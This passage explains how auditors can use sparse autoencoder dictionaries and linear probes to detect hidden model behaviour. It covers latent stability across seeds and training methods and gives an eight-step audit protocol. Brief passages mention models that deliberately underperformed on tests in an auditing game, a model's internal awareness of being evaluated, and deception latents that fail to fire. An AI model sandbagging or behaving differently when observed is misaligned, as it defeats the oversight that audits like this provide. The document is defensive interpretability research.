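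The certificates remained informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when they replaced all of them.

The main problem for an audit is that the certificate covers an average. If one text in 10,000 shows a dangerous behaviour and the reconstruction fails completely on it, the average loss changes by at most 0.0017 bits, and the margin in the example above is more than 400 times that. Testing only on examples of the behaviour would avoid this problem, but with 100 examples the margin would be about 7.5 bits, more than the model's total loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and do not address whether individual latents are meaningful.

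They also varied the number of active latents. The table shows roughly how many texts each model needed to pass a stricter version of the test, which has to hold for every possible pool of the same size:

| Active latents | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 774,000 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 61,000 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 128 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

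More active latents made certification easier, especially for Llama. But the researchers changed the number after training. The Llama dictionary normally uses 192 latents per token, and the other two were trained with an L1 penalty. The table therefore shows the harm from cutting latents in a finished dictionary, not the effect of training one at a lower L0.

### Agreement between training runs

If a latent represents something in the language model, a second dictionary trained from a different seed should usually contain it too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the roughly 131,000 latents in a dictionary for one MLP in Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds.

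The figure depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two definitions. A latent is "paired" if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of any latent in the other dictionary. It is "shared" only if one-to-one matching matches it to the same latent for both encoder and decoder directions, with both similarities above 0.7.

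Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a looser test, similar to pairing, on many more runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They then compared other values of L0 and other training methods:

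| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Raising L0 from 32 to 80 more than doubled the share of unstable latents with TopK, but a similar increase made little difference with JumpReLU. The JumpReLU dictionary with an L0 of 93 explained as much variance as the TopK dictionary with an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. An auditor who needs reproducible latents may therefore gain more from changing the training method than from lowering L0.

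Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. These results are reassuring for a study of ordinary text but less so for an audit, because a latent for a rare behaviour also seldom fires and has little effect on average loss.

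A latent that doesn't recur across runs may still reflect something real. The unstable latents in different runs covered much the same subspace, so the runs seem to have divided the same information in different ways. A latent can also recur in every run and still be wrong, because every run may absorb the same feature.

Agreement between runs also distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, which automated interpretability scores do poorly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across runs.

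The amount of training data also affects which latents a dictionary learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict definition of a shared latent. Only 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that training has settled on a particular set of latents. For example, one latent in a briefly trained L1 dictionary seemed to represent medical topics, while its closest match in the reference responded to mathematics and code.

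More data doesn't solve the problem entirely, since about 8% of latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. They also built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief tuning, the new dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. The risk for an auditor is that this method could discard the only latent for an unusual behaviour. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes solving a sparse coding problem for each activation instead, and reports better agreement between runs at several widths and sparsity levels.

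### When to use a probe and when to use a dictionary

A linear probe is a better choice than a dictionary when the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples. It takes little compute to train, doesn't require choosing an L0, and uses the whole activation, including the part that a dictionary leaves out. Smith and colleagues expect probes to be useful for low-compute monitoring of the most capable models.

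However, a dictionary can help reveal when a probe has learned the wrong thing. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe, so their comparison slightly understates the value of the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors without a dictionary, by looking at the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly.

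Dictionaries are most useful when nobody has labelled the behaviour or thought to look for it. Marks sees even more value in them when people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might depend on what people already believe instead of on what the model represents as true. If the two agree in all the available data, a probe can't learn to distinguish them, but a person who understood the relevant latents might be able to.

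In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues similarly removed gender-related latents from a biased classifier without using gender labels. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well, which makes the result less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if auditors put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

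Questioning the model may not be enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which ones deliberately underperformed on tests. Smith and colleagues still expect dictionaries to help with exploratory debugging of unexplained failures.

### A protocol with several values of L0

Goodfire has found that narrower and sparser dictionaries than usual are better for steering, but expects them to be worse for classification. An auditor who needs to do both should therefore keep more than one dictionary. For a middle layer of a model like Gemma 2 2B, L0 values of 50, 100 and 200 would be a reasonable set:

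1. Define the behaviour, list its subtypes, and decide how costly a miss is compared with a false alarm. Collect examples of each subtype and set some aside, including whole subtypes and unfamiliar contexts.
2. Train a linear probe on the raw activations. If a latent detects the behaviour less well than the probe, use the probe as the alarm.
3. Train or obtain dictionaries at the three L0 values with the same width and layer, and at least two seeds for each. Check whether the publisher removed any latents.
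4. Look for leads in the dictionary with an L0 of 50, where each token has the fewest latents to read. Find the closest matches in the other dictionaries and read the transcripts on which they disagree.
5. Measure recall separately for each subtype, and use the probe to check the misses for absorption.
6. Change the latent's strength and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic ran a related test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when it inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measured the effects in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving.
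7. Insert each reconstruction while the model performs the audited behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, that dictionary can't fully explain it.
8. Question the model with many varied prompts, whatever the latents show, and search the training data if it is available.

The disagreements in step 4 also give a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. Suppose a latent finds 80 real cases and a probe finds 60, including 48 that the latent also found. If the two methods miss cases independently, the total is about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together they have found 92, so about eight remain. If both methods miss forged invoices, the true number is higher, but you can't tell this from the counts.

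If the audit finds a problem, the transcripts and the model's behaviour are the main evidence, and the L0 of the dictionary that led to them hardly matters. If it finds nothing, the auditor should report the number of transcripts, the recall for each subtype, and the L0 and seed of every dictionary used. Reporting only that no deception latent fired is not enough, because a reader can't tell whether the model was honest or the latent failed to fire when the model was deceptive.
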